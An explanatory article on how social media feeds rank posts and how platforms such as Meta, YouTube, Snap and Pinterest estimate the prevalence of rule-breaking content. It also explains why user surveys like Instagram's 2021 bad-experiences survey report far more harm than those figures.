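# How social media platforms measure exposure to harmful content and test their recommendation systems against users' wellbeing

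## What does a recommendation feed do, and what counts as harm in it?

A recommendation feed is a stream of posts or videos that a social media platform chooses and orders for each user. Examples include Facebook's Feed, YouTube's home page, and the For You pages of TikTok and X. Platforms hold far more material than anyone could look through. In January 2021, Facebook said that each of its more than 2 billion users had more than a thousand posts that could appear in their feed. What a user sees first therefore depends on the platform's recommendation policy, the rules, weights and filters it uses to choose and order posts. Most of these policies rely on engagement, the industry's term for recorded user activity such as clicks, watch time, comments, shares and return visits.

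In a comparison of five large platforms, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University observes that parents worry about what endless scrolling does to children, politicians suspect bias, and many users find feeds hard to put down. The companies respond by publishing estimates of prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content, and by running experiments on changes to the feed. Their numbers often don't match what users report, partly because people mean different things by harm.

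### From a thousand posts to one screen

All the platforms in the Knight comparison gather candidate posts, rank them, and assemble the result into a feed. X (2026) is a convenient example because it has published code for its For You feed with a description of each step.

X draws candidate posts from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. The system cannot examine every post on the rest of the platform in detail for every user, so one part of a model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another part does the same for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers match the user's most closely. It then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. Facebook similarly uses a lightweight model to pick about 500 posts for closer ranking, according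 to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*.

The system then predicts how the user will respond to each remaining candidate. X's model estimates the probability of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, muting its author and reporting it. Meta lists over 100 prediction models for Facebook's Feed. Some predict other people's responses, such as how many further comments a post will draw if the user shares it. Others lower a post's place in the feed if they predict a high chance that the user will hide it, report it or react with anger.

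Social media companies presumably care about revenue and about users who come back next year, but their feeds rank posts by predicted clicks and comments. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that engagement provides feedback on every post shown, whereas nobody has a good way to connect the choice of one post to its long-term results. Developers know that engagement is only a proxy for the company's goals. YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time because its pages were filling with misleading thumbnail images.

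### The value model

The platform now has a handful of probabilities for each post and needs a single order. It gets one from a value model, a formula that combines the predicted actions into one score. X's version multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Suppose a platform predicts only whether a user will like or comment on a post. Post A, a photo of a friend's new dog, has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment. Post B, an argument about local parking, has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment.

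| Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1, comment 15 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | 0.04 + 0.45 = 0.49 | B |
| Like 1, comment 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 | A |
| Like 1, comment 15, B's score halved | 0.25 | 0.245 | A |

The posts and the user are the same in every row. With these probabilities, B ranks above A when a comment counts for more than three likes, so a platform that weights comments heavily will show this user more quarrelsome posts and fewer dog posts, whether or not anyone there intended it. Facebook's formula has at times weighted comments far more heavily than likes.

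X released the actual weights in its ranking algorithm in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. Social Media Today, drawing on a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code, put a like at 0.5 points, a repost at about 1, a reply at about 5, a copied link at about 20, a mute at −59 and a report at −234. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability that the user will take that action, not by the number of times others have taken it. A predicted 0.1% chance that the user will report a post therefore takes 0.234 points off its score, about as much as a 47% chance of a like adds.

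Such figures date quickly because platforms often adjust their weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* warned when Twitter, now X, first published ranking code in 2023. X's weights have changed again since August. Mick, a commentator who keeps a running account of the code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports that the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" went from −43.2 to −55.72 by early December 2026. Such changes can reorder a whole feed, and they are easy to make because the formula is separate from the models that make the predictions. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X, notes that a platform can change how it combines predictions without retraining anything.

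### Filters and demotion

After scoring posts, X lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already has one in the batch, and Facebook avoids long runs of posts from the same Page or Group. Facebook then mixes in advertisements and recommended posts from strangers.

Platforms have two other tools for unwelcome material, filtering and demotion. A filter removes a post from the feed. While gathering candidates, Facebook leaves out posts it has flagged as rule-breaking. X drops spam, gore and deleted posts in a last check after ranking. Demotion lowers a post's score so that fewer people see it, but leaves the post up. In the last row of the table, a demotion that halves B's score is just enough to put A ahead. A 40% cut would have left B still first, at 0.294.

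A small demotion can thus have no effect, while a slightly larger one greatly reduces a post's reach. Narayanan found the same pattern in a simulation of a post spreading from user to user. Cutting each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% barely changed how far it spread, but a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. The model is deliberately simple, and Narayanan attaches no importance to the exact numbers, but the mechanism is plausible because people who don't see a post can't pass it on. Demotion is also hard to detect from outside the platform. A demoted post still appears in some followers' feeds, and ordinary posts get low reach often enough that low reach doesn't prove a post was demoted.

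### Which harms a content rule can catch

The plainest case of harm is violating content, meaning posts that break the platform's published rules, such as a threat of violence or an offer to sell drugs. Software and human reviewers miss some of these posts and flag some innocent ones. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, also note that people contest the meaning of both "hate speech" and "misinformation", and that labels for them can carry bias against marginalised groups.

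Borderline content comes close to breaking a platform's rules but stays within them, such as a picture just short of nudity or an insult just short of abuse. Rules about removal do not cover this content, but stricter rules about promotion can. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a system in which a post must satisfy a separate set of Recommendation Guidelines, as well as the ordinary Community Standards, before Facebook will recommend it to people who do not follow its author. Some posts may therefore stay on the site without being recommended to those people. Some content will always fall just within the stricter rules too.

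Cumulative harm comes from the quantity of content a user sees. One dieting video does most people no harm, but several hundred in a month may do a good deal of harm to a fourteen-year-old who has begun to skip meals, even though each one could pass review. A rule applied to each video separately cannot prevent this unless it bans dieting videos for everyone. The ranking formula that X describes has a similar limitation, because its model scores each candidate post without reference to the others. This keeps scores consistent and lets the system store and reuse them. The adjustment for repeated authors does not help much when forty different people post the same sort of video. To limit cumulative harm, a platform has to track how much each user has already seen on each subject and act on the total.

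A definition of harm also has to allow for differences between people. Kovacs and colleagues joined 22.9 million film ratings to content warnings that viewers had voted on, such as whether a film contains blood or the death of a parent. Films with blood or gore have lower ratings overall, yet in a random sample of 1,000 users, 57.3% rated them higher on average than films without. A single rule would not suit both these users and the rest, so the team proposes a measure for each user: the share of top recommendations that carry a given warning, divided by the share in that person's own history. A result above one means that the system recommends a larger share of that material than the user had been choosing. The data cover films and fan fiction, which already have warnings, whereas a social media platform would first have to label its posts.

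Other users can do harm directly, through bullying, threats or unwanted sexual advances. Content rules catch some of this. For example, a classifier (software that sorts content into categories) can detect a slur in a public comment. But a private message that says "you look nice today" doesn't break a content rule in itself, and whether it is menacing depends on who sent it, how old the recipient is and how many times the recipient has asked the sender to stop. Rules about accounts and contact do more to prevent this kind of harm, such as a default that keeps unknown adults from messaging children. The feed also affects the risk, because platforms recommend people and groups as well as posts and so help decide who meets whom.

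Excessive use has the least to do with content rules. Someone who scrolls until three in the morning may have watched only cooking videos. If there is a problem, it is the amount of use, the lost sleep or work, and perhaps design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Engagement counts are especially misleading here because the last two hours of scrolling count as success.

### Integrity teams and growth teams

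Integrity is the industry's name for reducing harmful content and behaviour on a platform. Integrity teams build the classifiers that estimate whether a post breaks a rule, decide how strongly to demote posts, and look for networks of fake accounts and ways people might abuse a new feature. They succeed when users see less harmful content or suffer less harmful behaviour. Growth teams are responsible for how many people use the product and how much they use it. Researchers at the Knight First Amendment Institute say these teams typically target session length, engagement and return visits per day, because these measures represent the attention that a company sells to advertisers.

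The aims partly overlap, since spam drives people away and advertisers dislike appearing beside gore. They conflict over posts like the parking quarrel, which draws comments because it makes people cross. If an integrity team demotes it, comments fall, and so do the growth team's figures. Someone then has to decide how much lost activity a given reduction in harm is worth, because the formula doesn't determine that.

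### What wellbeing means

Wellbeing covers how people feel and how they function. Researchers measure it in several ways that are not interchangeable. Momentary mood is how a person feels now, and researchers may ask about it by phone several times a day. Life satisfaction is a person's considered judgement of their life as a whole. To measure it, researchers usually ask people how much they agree with five statements, and the answers tend to change slowly. Clinical symptoms can be measured with the PHQ-9, a common screening form for depression. People report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine problems, such as poor sleep or loss of interest, and their answers give a total from 0 to 27. A change to a feed might slightly improve average mood without changing anyone's symptoms enough for a doctor to notice.

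Regret about time spent is a judgement about the use itself. A person can enjoy an hour of videos, wish afterwards that they had gone to bed, and report the same life satisfaction as before. Facebook asks some users whether a post was "worth your time" and trains models to predict the answer for other posts. The answer is a closer measure of regret than a click is, but it covers only one post, and a user can find each post worthwhile and still regret spending a long evening on them.

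### How platforms test a change

*Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes how designers usually test a change to a recommendation system. They try the idea on stored data, sometimes show it to a small group of users, and then test it on the live product. The live test is normally an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the changed version and others do not. Because the groups are random, a difference between them that is too large to be luck is the effect of the change. The team picks a measure it hopes to improve, and also guardrail metrics, which the change must not worsen beyond a set limit. For example, a team that changes the weight given to comments might require comments to rise without user reports increasing by more than 1%. Most tests are short and can miss slow effects, such as misleading headlines that raise clicks at first but drive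 readers away months later. A company may therefore also keep a holdout, a random group that stays on the old version for months. In these experiments, the company records clicks and watch time automatically for every user, but it can measure mood and life satisfaction only by surveying both groups, and only for the people who reply.

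## How do platforms estimate how often harmful content is seen?

Platforms record every view, but they don't know exactly which views were of rule-breaking posts, because their software would already have removed most of the posts it recognised as breaking the rules. They estimate the share of views that went to such posts by taking a sample of views and having people or AI models check each sampled post against the rules. Meta calls this share prevalence, and YouTube and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, call it the violative view rate.

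### Why platforms count views

In Meta's *Prevalence*, a guide to the measure, the company describes dividing its estimate of violating views by its estimate of all views on Facebook or Instagram. If prevalence for nudity is 0.20%, then 20 of every 10,000 views showed a post that broke the nudity rule. A view occurs when a post appears on someone's screen, and opening a photo or video to full size also counts as one. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, write the same definition as a formula for Pinterest, the image-sharing platform where they work:

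Prevalence = Σ (views of a post × 1 if it breaks the rule, 0 if it doesn't) ÷ Σ (views of a post)

Prevalence is based on views, so if a thousand rule-breaking posts get no views and one gets a million, only that one affects prevalence. A count of posts would mostly reflect the thousand that nobody saw.

Meta could have emphasised other numbers, such as the proactive rate, which is the share of removed posts that its software found before any user reported them. For hate speech this rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but as Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) points out, the rate doesn't show how much the company missed. Software might find 97 of every 100 posts that a company removes while thousands more stay up. User reports are incomplete too. Dobi and colleagues note that people under-report many harms, and that some don't report material they sought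 out. At Pinterest, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed reports.

Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* compares prevalence to air quality monitoring. Regulators sample the air to find the concentration of nitrogen dioxide, and Meta samples views to find the concentration of violating content. Prevalence has the advantage of covering every way a bad post can reach people, whether the software finds it too late, it waits in a queue for review, a reviewer wrongly clears it, or nobody notices it. The number of removals is much harder to interpret, because it rises both when a company works harder and when more people post abuse. Meta went further in its *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022), saying that prevalence gives the best answer to the question "How safe is the platform?"

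### From a sample to an estimate

Suppose a platform draws 100,000 views at random and reviewers find that 50 of them showed violating content. The estimate is 50 ÷ 100,000, or 0.05%. Another random sample might have contained 43 or 58, so the platform also reports a range. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

0.05% ± 1.96 × √(0.0005 × 0.9995 ÷ 100,000) = 0.05% ± 0.014%

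The interval runs from about 0.036% to 0.064%, which is wide for such a large sample. Halving its width would require sampling four times as many views. For the rarest violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit because its reviewers often find too few examples to estimate a rate. If reviewers found no violations in 100,000 views, the platform could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.003%.

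Platforms reduce the cost by looking harder where violations are likely, a technique called stratified sampling. Meta samples some parts of its apps more heavily than others. If people saw a certain violation more often in Groups than in Feed, for example, it would draw extra views from Groups. YouTube uses a classifier that gives each video a risk score. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, illustrated the method with an invented population of views, of which 0.2% are violating, and a daily sample of 4,000:

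| Risk score | Share of all views | Share of the sample | Violating share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 52.5% | 0.05% |
| Low | 10% | 20.7% | 0.5% |
| Middle | 5% | 14.6% | 1% |
| High | 1% | 6.4% | 5% |
| No score yet | 4% | 5.9% | 0.25% |

A simple random sample of 4,000 views would contain about 8 violations, while this sample would contain about 24. The platform then weights each row by its share of all views, so that the extra high-risk videos don't inflate the total. The standard error is about 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for the simple random sample, which would need roughly 6,800 views to be as precise. YouTube adjusts the sample sizes every day using the violation rates of the previous 90 days.

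Barnett, a statistician at MIT, concluded that the method was sound. Google commissioned and paid for the assessment, which did not cover YouTube's underlying data, the details of the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions. It is therefore good evidence about the sampling but provides little evidence that the labels are accurate.

Pinterest applies the same idea to individual posts. A post's chance of selection depends on its views and on a risk score, and the calculation later divides by that chance. A post that was ten times as likely to enter the sample because it looked risky counts for a tenth as much. If the risk scores become less accurate, the interval widens, but the estimate does not become systematically too high or too low. Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations per sample as weighting by views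 alone would have found. An AI model labels the sampled posts and people check some of its decisions, which together costs about 5% as much as human review. Pinterest can now measure prevalence daily instead of monthly or quarterly, and can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in the rate.

### When reviewers make mistakes

The interval in the worked example allows for luck in drawing the sample but assumes that every label is right. Suppose instead that reviewers catch 80% of violations and wrongly flag 0.03% of harmless views. Nearly all of the 100,000 views are harmless, so reviewers wrongly flag about 30 of them. That leaves only 20 real violations among the 50 they flagged. Those 20 are 80% of the true number, which must be 25. The estimate falls to 0.025%, half the original figure and well outside its 95% interval. Dobi and colleagues give the general formula, which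 epidemiologists devised for medical screening tests:

True rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

= (0.05% − 0.03%) ÷ (80% − 0.03%) ≈ 0.025%

When violations are this rare, the corrected estimate depends heavily on the false-flag rate. The estimate would be back at 0.05% if the false-flag rate were 0.01%, and zero if it were 0.05%. Measuring the rate that precisely is hard. A platform that tested its reviewers on 10,000 harmless posts would expect three mistakes at a rate of 0.03% and one at a rate of 0.01%, and chance could easily hide the difference.

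Meta may have two people review a sampled post, with a third to break ties, and acknowledges that the remaining mistakes can affect the result. Pinterest prefers to leave the correction for such mistakes out of its main metric and track error rates over time. Dobi and colleagues found that, for many of Pinterest's rules, daily changes in the estimates come less from sampling error than from how labellers interpret the rule and from changes in what people post, and a larger sample doesn't help with either of these.

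Changes in measurement have moved Meta's published figures several times. In the second quarter of 2024, better training for labellers raised the measured rate of violent and graphic content on Facebook, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). A year later, the reported rate of nudity on Instagram rose, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed to better measurement rather than an actual increase in views. Meta is probably right that such changes make the figures more accurate, but they also make quarters harder to compare.

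### The published figures

The Facebook and Instagram figures below come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the YouTube figures from Google's *Transparency Report*, and the Snapchat figures from Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Platform | Content | Period | Share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Violent and graphic | April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
| Instagram | Violent and graphic | April–June 2026 | 0.14–0.15% |
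| Facebook | Adult nudity and sexual activity | April–June 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
| YouTube | All violations except spam | October–December 2024 | 0.08–0.09% |
| Snapchat | All violations | July–December 2025 | about 0.01% |
| Snapchat | Sexual content | July–December 2025 | 0.005% |
| Snapchat | Threats and violence | July–December 2025 | 0.002% |
| Snapchat | Hate speech | July–December 2025 | 0.0002% |

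Pinterest has the most fully described method of the four companies, but Dobi and colleagues keep its actual rates confidential.

These figures can't be compared directly, even though YouTube's is eight times Snapchat's, because each company applies its own rules and counts different events. YouTube counts a view when somebody watches a video for any length of time, whereas Facebook counts one when a post appears on the screen as the user scrolls. Snap counts views of Snaps, which are photos and short videos, and of Stories, which are collections of Snaps.

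Comparisons over time within one platform are somewhat safer. YouTube's rate was between 0.63% and 0.72% at the end of 2017, and by late 2024 it had fallen by almost 90%. A decline that large is unlikely to be sampling error, and better detection is a plausible cause. But Google says that it keeps improving its method and that each figure reflects the method used at the time. The rate halved between the second and third quarters of 2021, which could reflect a change in enforcement or in measurement.

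A percentage also makes the problem look small. On a platform with ten billion views a day, a rate of 0.1% means ten million daily views of violating content. When YouTube first published its rate in 2021, the NZ Herald reported that the company would not disclose the total number of views behind it.

### What changed at Meta in 2025

In January 2025, Meta narrowed its rules on hateful conduct, allowing some posts it had forbidden. It also relaxed enforcement by relying more on users to report less severe violations and by requiring more confidence that a post broke a rule before removing it. Its software continued to scan for illegal and severe violations.

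Loosening a rule lowers prevalence, while weakening enforcement raises it. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 views show posts that break a rule, and the company rewrites the rule to allow 8 of the 20. Prevalence falls from 0.20% to 0.12%, although users see the same feeds as before. If weaker enforcement then lets through another 8 views of posts that the new rule forbids, prevalence returns to 0.20%. The company can truthfully report no change, yet 28 of every 10,000 views now show posts that the old rule would have banned.

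Meta published the first results in May 2025. It said in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States while prevalence stayed largely the same for most kinds of violation. The two exceptions were on Facebook, where the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Engadget observed in *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* that Meta was presenting the results as a victory.

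SMEX, a digital rights group, argued that Meta's new figures could not be compared with earlier ones. This is true where the rules changed, because posts that no longer break the rules drop out of the count. SMEX also argued that Meta would find fewer violations because its systems were looking for fewer. That argument is weaker because it applies to the number of posts removed. Reviewers label the prevalence sample separately, so posts that the enforcement software missed can still turn up in it. Weaker enforcement of an unchanged rule should therefore raise prevalence.

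Violent and graphic content on Facebook gives some evidence that it did. Meta's reports, including *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), give a different explanation for almost every movement:

| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce enforcement mistakes |
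| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and changes to how reviewers label samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The rate rose again in April to June 2025, between the first two 2025 rows, and Meta attributed this to its effort to make fewer mistakes. By its own account, then, the new approach to enforcement exposed people to more violent content. It is difficult to say how much more, because some of the rough tripling in the measured rate over eighteen months came from changes in labelling and some from the news. Meta also announced in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, which may account for part of the latest change.

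Hateful conduct is harder to assess because Meta narrowed its definition of it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers before and after the change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reported that threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and expressions of hate from 6,900 to more than 30,000. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) quoted Meta's response that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025." Both claims could be correct, because the group counted only comments aimed at a small set of politicians, and even a fourfold increase in those might barely affect prevalence across all views on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's figure also relies on the narrower definition, so it can't be used to determine whether users saw more of what the old rules banned.

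A stricter rule can raise the violative view rate. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a slight rise in the rate as a result, though viewers had not necessarily seen more gambling videos.

Companies can largely solve this problem by labelling the same sample of views under both the old and new rules. The difference between the two results is the effect of the rule change, and any remaining change in the figures has other causes. Pinterest does something similar when its definitions change, relabelling earlier samples so that its figures remain comparable. SMEX has asked Meta to disclose how policy changes affect its numbers, which Meta could measure by labelling a sample both ways.

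### What prevalence leaves out

Prevalence gives all violations of a rule the same weight, so a view of a crude insult adds as much to the count for bullying as a view of a sustained campaign of abuse. Meta acknowledges that this assumes harm is proportional to the number of views. Separate figures for each rule help a little. Snap also publishes a rate for "severe harms", but at 0.0003% it is lower than the company's 0.001% rate for child sexual exploitation and abuse alone, so the two figures evidently use different definitions.

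Prevalence is an average, so it also doesn't show how exposure is distributed among users. If a million users each view 100 posts a day and prevalence is 0.05%, there are 50,000 violating views a day. Those views might be spread across 50,000 people who see one each, or they might fill the entire feeds of 500 people. Most of those 500 would be in far more danger than anyone in the first group, but prevalence would be the same. The comparison with air pollution fails here because people on the same street breathe much the same air but can have completely different feeds.

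Platforms have the records to distinguish the two cases. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* already separates views from viewers for popular posts, so one person who sees a post once a day for a week counts as seven views and one viewer. Dobi and colleagues suggest measuring user reach, the share of a day's active users who saw at least one violating post. In the example, reach is 5% in the first case and 0.05% in the second. Reach alone would make the second case look better, so a platform would need to publish both numbers, and preferably also how much the most exposed users saw. Pinterest's team has left developing the measure fully to future work.

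Meta's prevalence figures cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but not private conversations on Messenger or Instagram Direct. Threats, sexual approaches to children and blackmail often happen in private messages, so a low prevalence figure is poor evidence that they are rare.

Prevalence also leaves out harmful content that the rules allow. The team that runs the Neely Social Media Index, a survey of American adults, made this point after Twitter said that more than 99% of what people saw there was healthy. In *How User Experience Metrics complement "Content that Requires Enforcement"*, they listed posts that users had described as bad for the world, including misleading political claims, cruel remarks about people's bodies and "constant arguing between people". Most of these probably broke no rule. The team did not want Twitter to remove most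 of them, but objected to treating everything within the rules as healthy. This gap is one reason surveys find much more harm than prevalence figures suggest. It also means that prevalence can't detect cumulative harm, since a feed of nothing but permitted dieting videos scores zero.

Finally, users may not notice the harmful content in a post they are counted as viewing. Meta's reviewers check the whole of a sampled post even if the user saw only part of it, so some views counted as violating may be of posts whose offending part never reached the screen. Other users see the whole post but scroll past without taking it in. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) studied six months of records from a news app and found a wide gap between what the system offered and what people chose. The day's list of recommendations contained the article a user clicked only about 11% of the time,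 compared with 9% for comparison lists drawn from the same day's recommendations. Many readers had reached their articles through headlines, notifications and other parts of the app. These results are only a rough guide to social media, partly because the app's records did not show whether a recommended article appeared on the screen, as Meta's definition of a view requires.

If people ignore harmful and harmless posts equally often, their inattention does not change prevalence. But they may slow down to look at a fight or a car crash. If violent posts make up 0.2% of views and hold people's attention three times as long as other posts, they take up about 0.6% of viewing time. Platforms that record how long each post stays on the screen could calculate the share of viewing time from the sample they already label.

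## Why do users report more harm than the platforms' figures show?

In the summer of 2021, Instagram surveyed a sample of its users, and 25.3% said they had seen someone discriminate against others on the app in the past week. Soon afterwards, a Meta executive put the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at 0.05%. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* quotes both figures and accuses Meta of using prevalence to play down the problem. But the first figure is a share of people over a week and the second is a share of views, so they would differ widely even if everyone agreed on what counts as hate speech.

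### The 2021 Instagram survey

Instagram's researchers based the survey on a list of common complaints they called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF. In a presentation of the results that became public as a court exhibit, Instagram (2024) describes a random sample of users who answered between 27 June and 8 July 2021. CCDH puts their number at almost 240,000. Each person got questions about five issues, chosen at random from 22. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?", and people could answer that it had happened in the past week, longer ago, or never. Those who had experienced at least one of their five issues in the past week then got follow-up questions about one of them, such as where on Instagram it happened and how often.

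Meta already had a survey called TRIPS (Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey), which focused mainly on problems its rules covered, such as nudity and hate speech. BEEF added experiences that break no rule, such as feeling worse about yourself because of other people's posts. Both surveys, unlike a prevalence estimate, rely on users' memory and their own judgment of what counts.

The most quoted result is that 51.6% of respondents said that in the past week they had experienced at least one of the five issues they were asked about. This is a poor measure of harm, because the full list of 22 issues includes seeing too many ads, the app crashing, and too few people seeing one's posts. The figure also depends on how many issues each person is asked about. If every issue had an independent 13.5% chance of affecting a user, about 52% of users would report at least one of five issues, and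 96% would report at least one of all 22. Bad experiences probably cluster in the same people, so the total for 22 issues would be lower than 96%, but still above 51.6%.

The rates for single issues are more useful. In CCDH's figures, 30.3% of users reported seeing false or misleading content, 19.2% feeling worse about themselves, 11.9% receiving unwanted sexual advances and 6.7% seeing someone harm themselves or threaten to. Younger people generally reported more. Users aged 13 to 15 had the highest rate of any age group on 8 of the 22 issues, while those aged 45 and over had the lowest on 21.

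| Experience in the past seven days | Ages 13–15 | Uncorrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Saw someone bully another person | 28% | |
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | about 21% | 39.4% |
| Saw unwanted nudity | 19% | |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% | 24.4% |
| Saw violent, bloody or disturbing images that bothered them | 13% | |
| Were the target of bullying | about 12% | 21.8% |

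The figures for witnessed bullying, sexual advances and violent images come from Haidt and Rausch (2026), *Social media is harming adolescents*, and the figure for nudity comes from Claims Journal (2026), *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude*. The numbers in the last column, which still circulate, are percentages of the teenagers who had had at least one bad experience, not of all teenagers. They come from an email to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, from Arturo Béjar, who worked on the survey as a consultant. Béjar explains what they measure in his notes to the documents he later gave the US Senate, *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023). Since 54.1% of the age group had had a bad experience, multiplying the numbers by 0.541 roughly corrects them. For sexual advances, 24.4% becomes 13.2%, which matches Haidt and Rausch's figure. The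 two "about" figures in the table come from the same calculation.

Averages for the age group also hide differences between girls and boys. Among 13 to 15 year olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts. Boys were more likely than girls to have been bullied (14.4% compared with 8.6%).

### What Béjar argued

Béjar led Facebook's work on user safety as a director of engineering until 2015, and returned in 2019 to work on wellbeing at Instagram. His October 2021 email describes how someone commented "Get back to the kitchen" on his 16-year-old daughter's post about cars. The comment upset her but came nowhere near breaking a rule. She could delete it or block its author, who could then write the same thing to someone else.

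Béjar argued from cases like this and the survey that Meta was measuring and managing the wrong thing. He estimated that users reported 1% of their bad experiences and that Meta removed the content in 2% of those reports, so removal dealt with one bad experience in 5,000. He thought stricter rules would not help much because they lag behind behaviour and make wrongful removals more likely. He compared enforcement to the police, who are necessary but are not what makes a school or a dinner table feel safe. He wanted Instagram to ask people regularly what had happened to them, set goals for reducing bad experiences, and tell people who wrote hurtful comments how others had received them.

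The one-in-5,000 figure is weaker than it looks because it is based on the 51%, which includes complaints about ads and crashes that users would not expect a content report to fix. Béjar was careful to put his main claim as a question, asking what would follow if rules covered only "a single digit percentage" of what was harming people. He said that Meta did not know the real percentage and asked the company to find out.

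### How both figures can be true

Suppose users see 300 posts a day each, or 2,100 a week, and prevalence is 0.05%. The average user then has 2,100 × 0.0005 = 1.05 violating views a week. If every view carries the same risk for everybody, the share of users who see at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^2,100 ≈ 65%

A platform and its users could both be right if the platform reported that 99.95% of a week's views were free of violations and two-thirds of users reported seeing a violation that week. If the same violating views, an average of 1.05 per user per week, all went to 5% of users, those users would see an average of 21 each and the other 95% would see none.

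| Who gets the violating views | Users who see at least one in a week | Average number each of them sees |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 65% | 1.6 |
| A quarter of users | about 25% | about 4 |
| One user in twenty | 5% | 21 |

A prevalence of 0.05% puts almost no limit on the number of people affected, because that number also depends on how violations are spread across users and how many posts each person sees. If violations are spread evenly across users, someone who sees 100 posts a day has a 30% chance of seeing at least one in a week, and someone who sees 1,000 a day has a 97% chance.

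The survey results for hate are similar to the middle row. About a quarter of users had seen it, and CCDH reports that they saw it three or four times on average. That is about 0.9 sightings per user per week, or 0.04% of 2,100 views, slightly less than the prevalence Meta announced.

The close match is partly luck. Meta's figure was for Facebook, while the survey was about Instagram. The calculation assumes 300 views a day, and at 100 the result would be 0.13%. Instagram's researchers also counted "10 or more" sightings as 10, which lowers the average. Even so, the calculation shows that CCDH needs more than these two numbers to prove that Meta's definition leaves out most of the hate users see.

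The survey suggests that exposure is uneven. If every user had the same chance of seeing hate, an average of 0.9 sightings per user would mean that 59% of users saw it, about one and a half times each. In the survey, fewer people reported seeing hate, but they reported seeing it more often. This could mean that some feeds contain much more hate than others, or that some people recognise discrimination more quickly, perhaps because they are its targets.

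### Wider definitions

Some of the survey questions cover far more than Meta's rules prohibit. The bullying question includes insulting people, disrespecting them and leaving them out. The question about false or misleading content covers any falsehood, while Meta bans only some kinds.

Rule-breaking is also a poor guide to what users find harmful. In a Facebook research presentation among Béjar's documents, based on data from 2018, users rated borderline content as harmful as content that broke the rules. If that holds generally, a platform that removed every violation would still leave up material that its users find just as bad. The ratings do not show how common such material is, though, so they cannot provide the percentage that Béjar wanted.

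How a survey defines harmful content can greatly change its results. Instagram asked users whether they had seen someone injure themselves or threaten to, and 6.7% said yes. The British research agency Revealing Reality (2025) used a broader category of suicide, self-harm, depression and eating-disorder content, and found that over a third of 13 to 17 year olds had seen the highest-risk material of this kind in the previous week. The surveys also differed in country, year and age group, so the definition accounts for only part of the difference in results.

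Meta's rules sometimes cover content that its questions to users leave out. Instagram asked users about nudity they "didn't want to see", but a banned pornographic video counts towards prevalence even if the viewer went looking for it.

### Private messages

Much of the worst behaviour in the survey happened in direct messages, where Meta does not measure prevalence. Of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% (about 8% of all users surveyed) said it had happened in direct messages. CCDH reports that 60.1% of people who had been bullied said the same. Strangers made 93.8% of the unwanted advances, and people the recipient knew offline made 2.1%.

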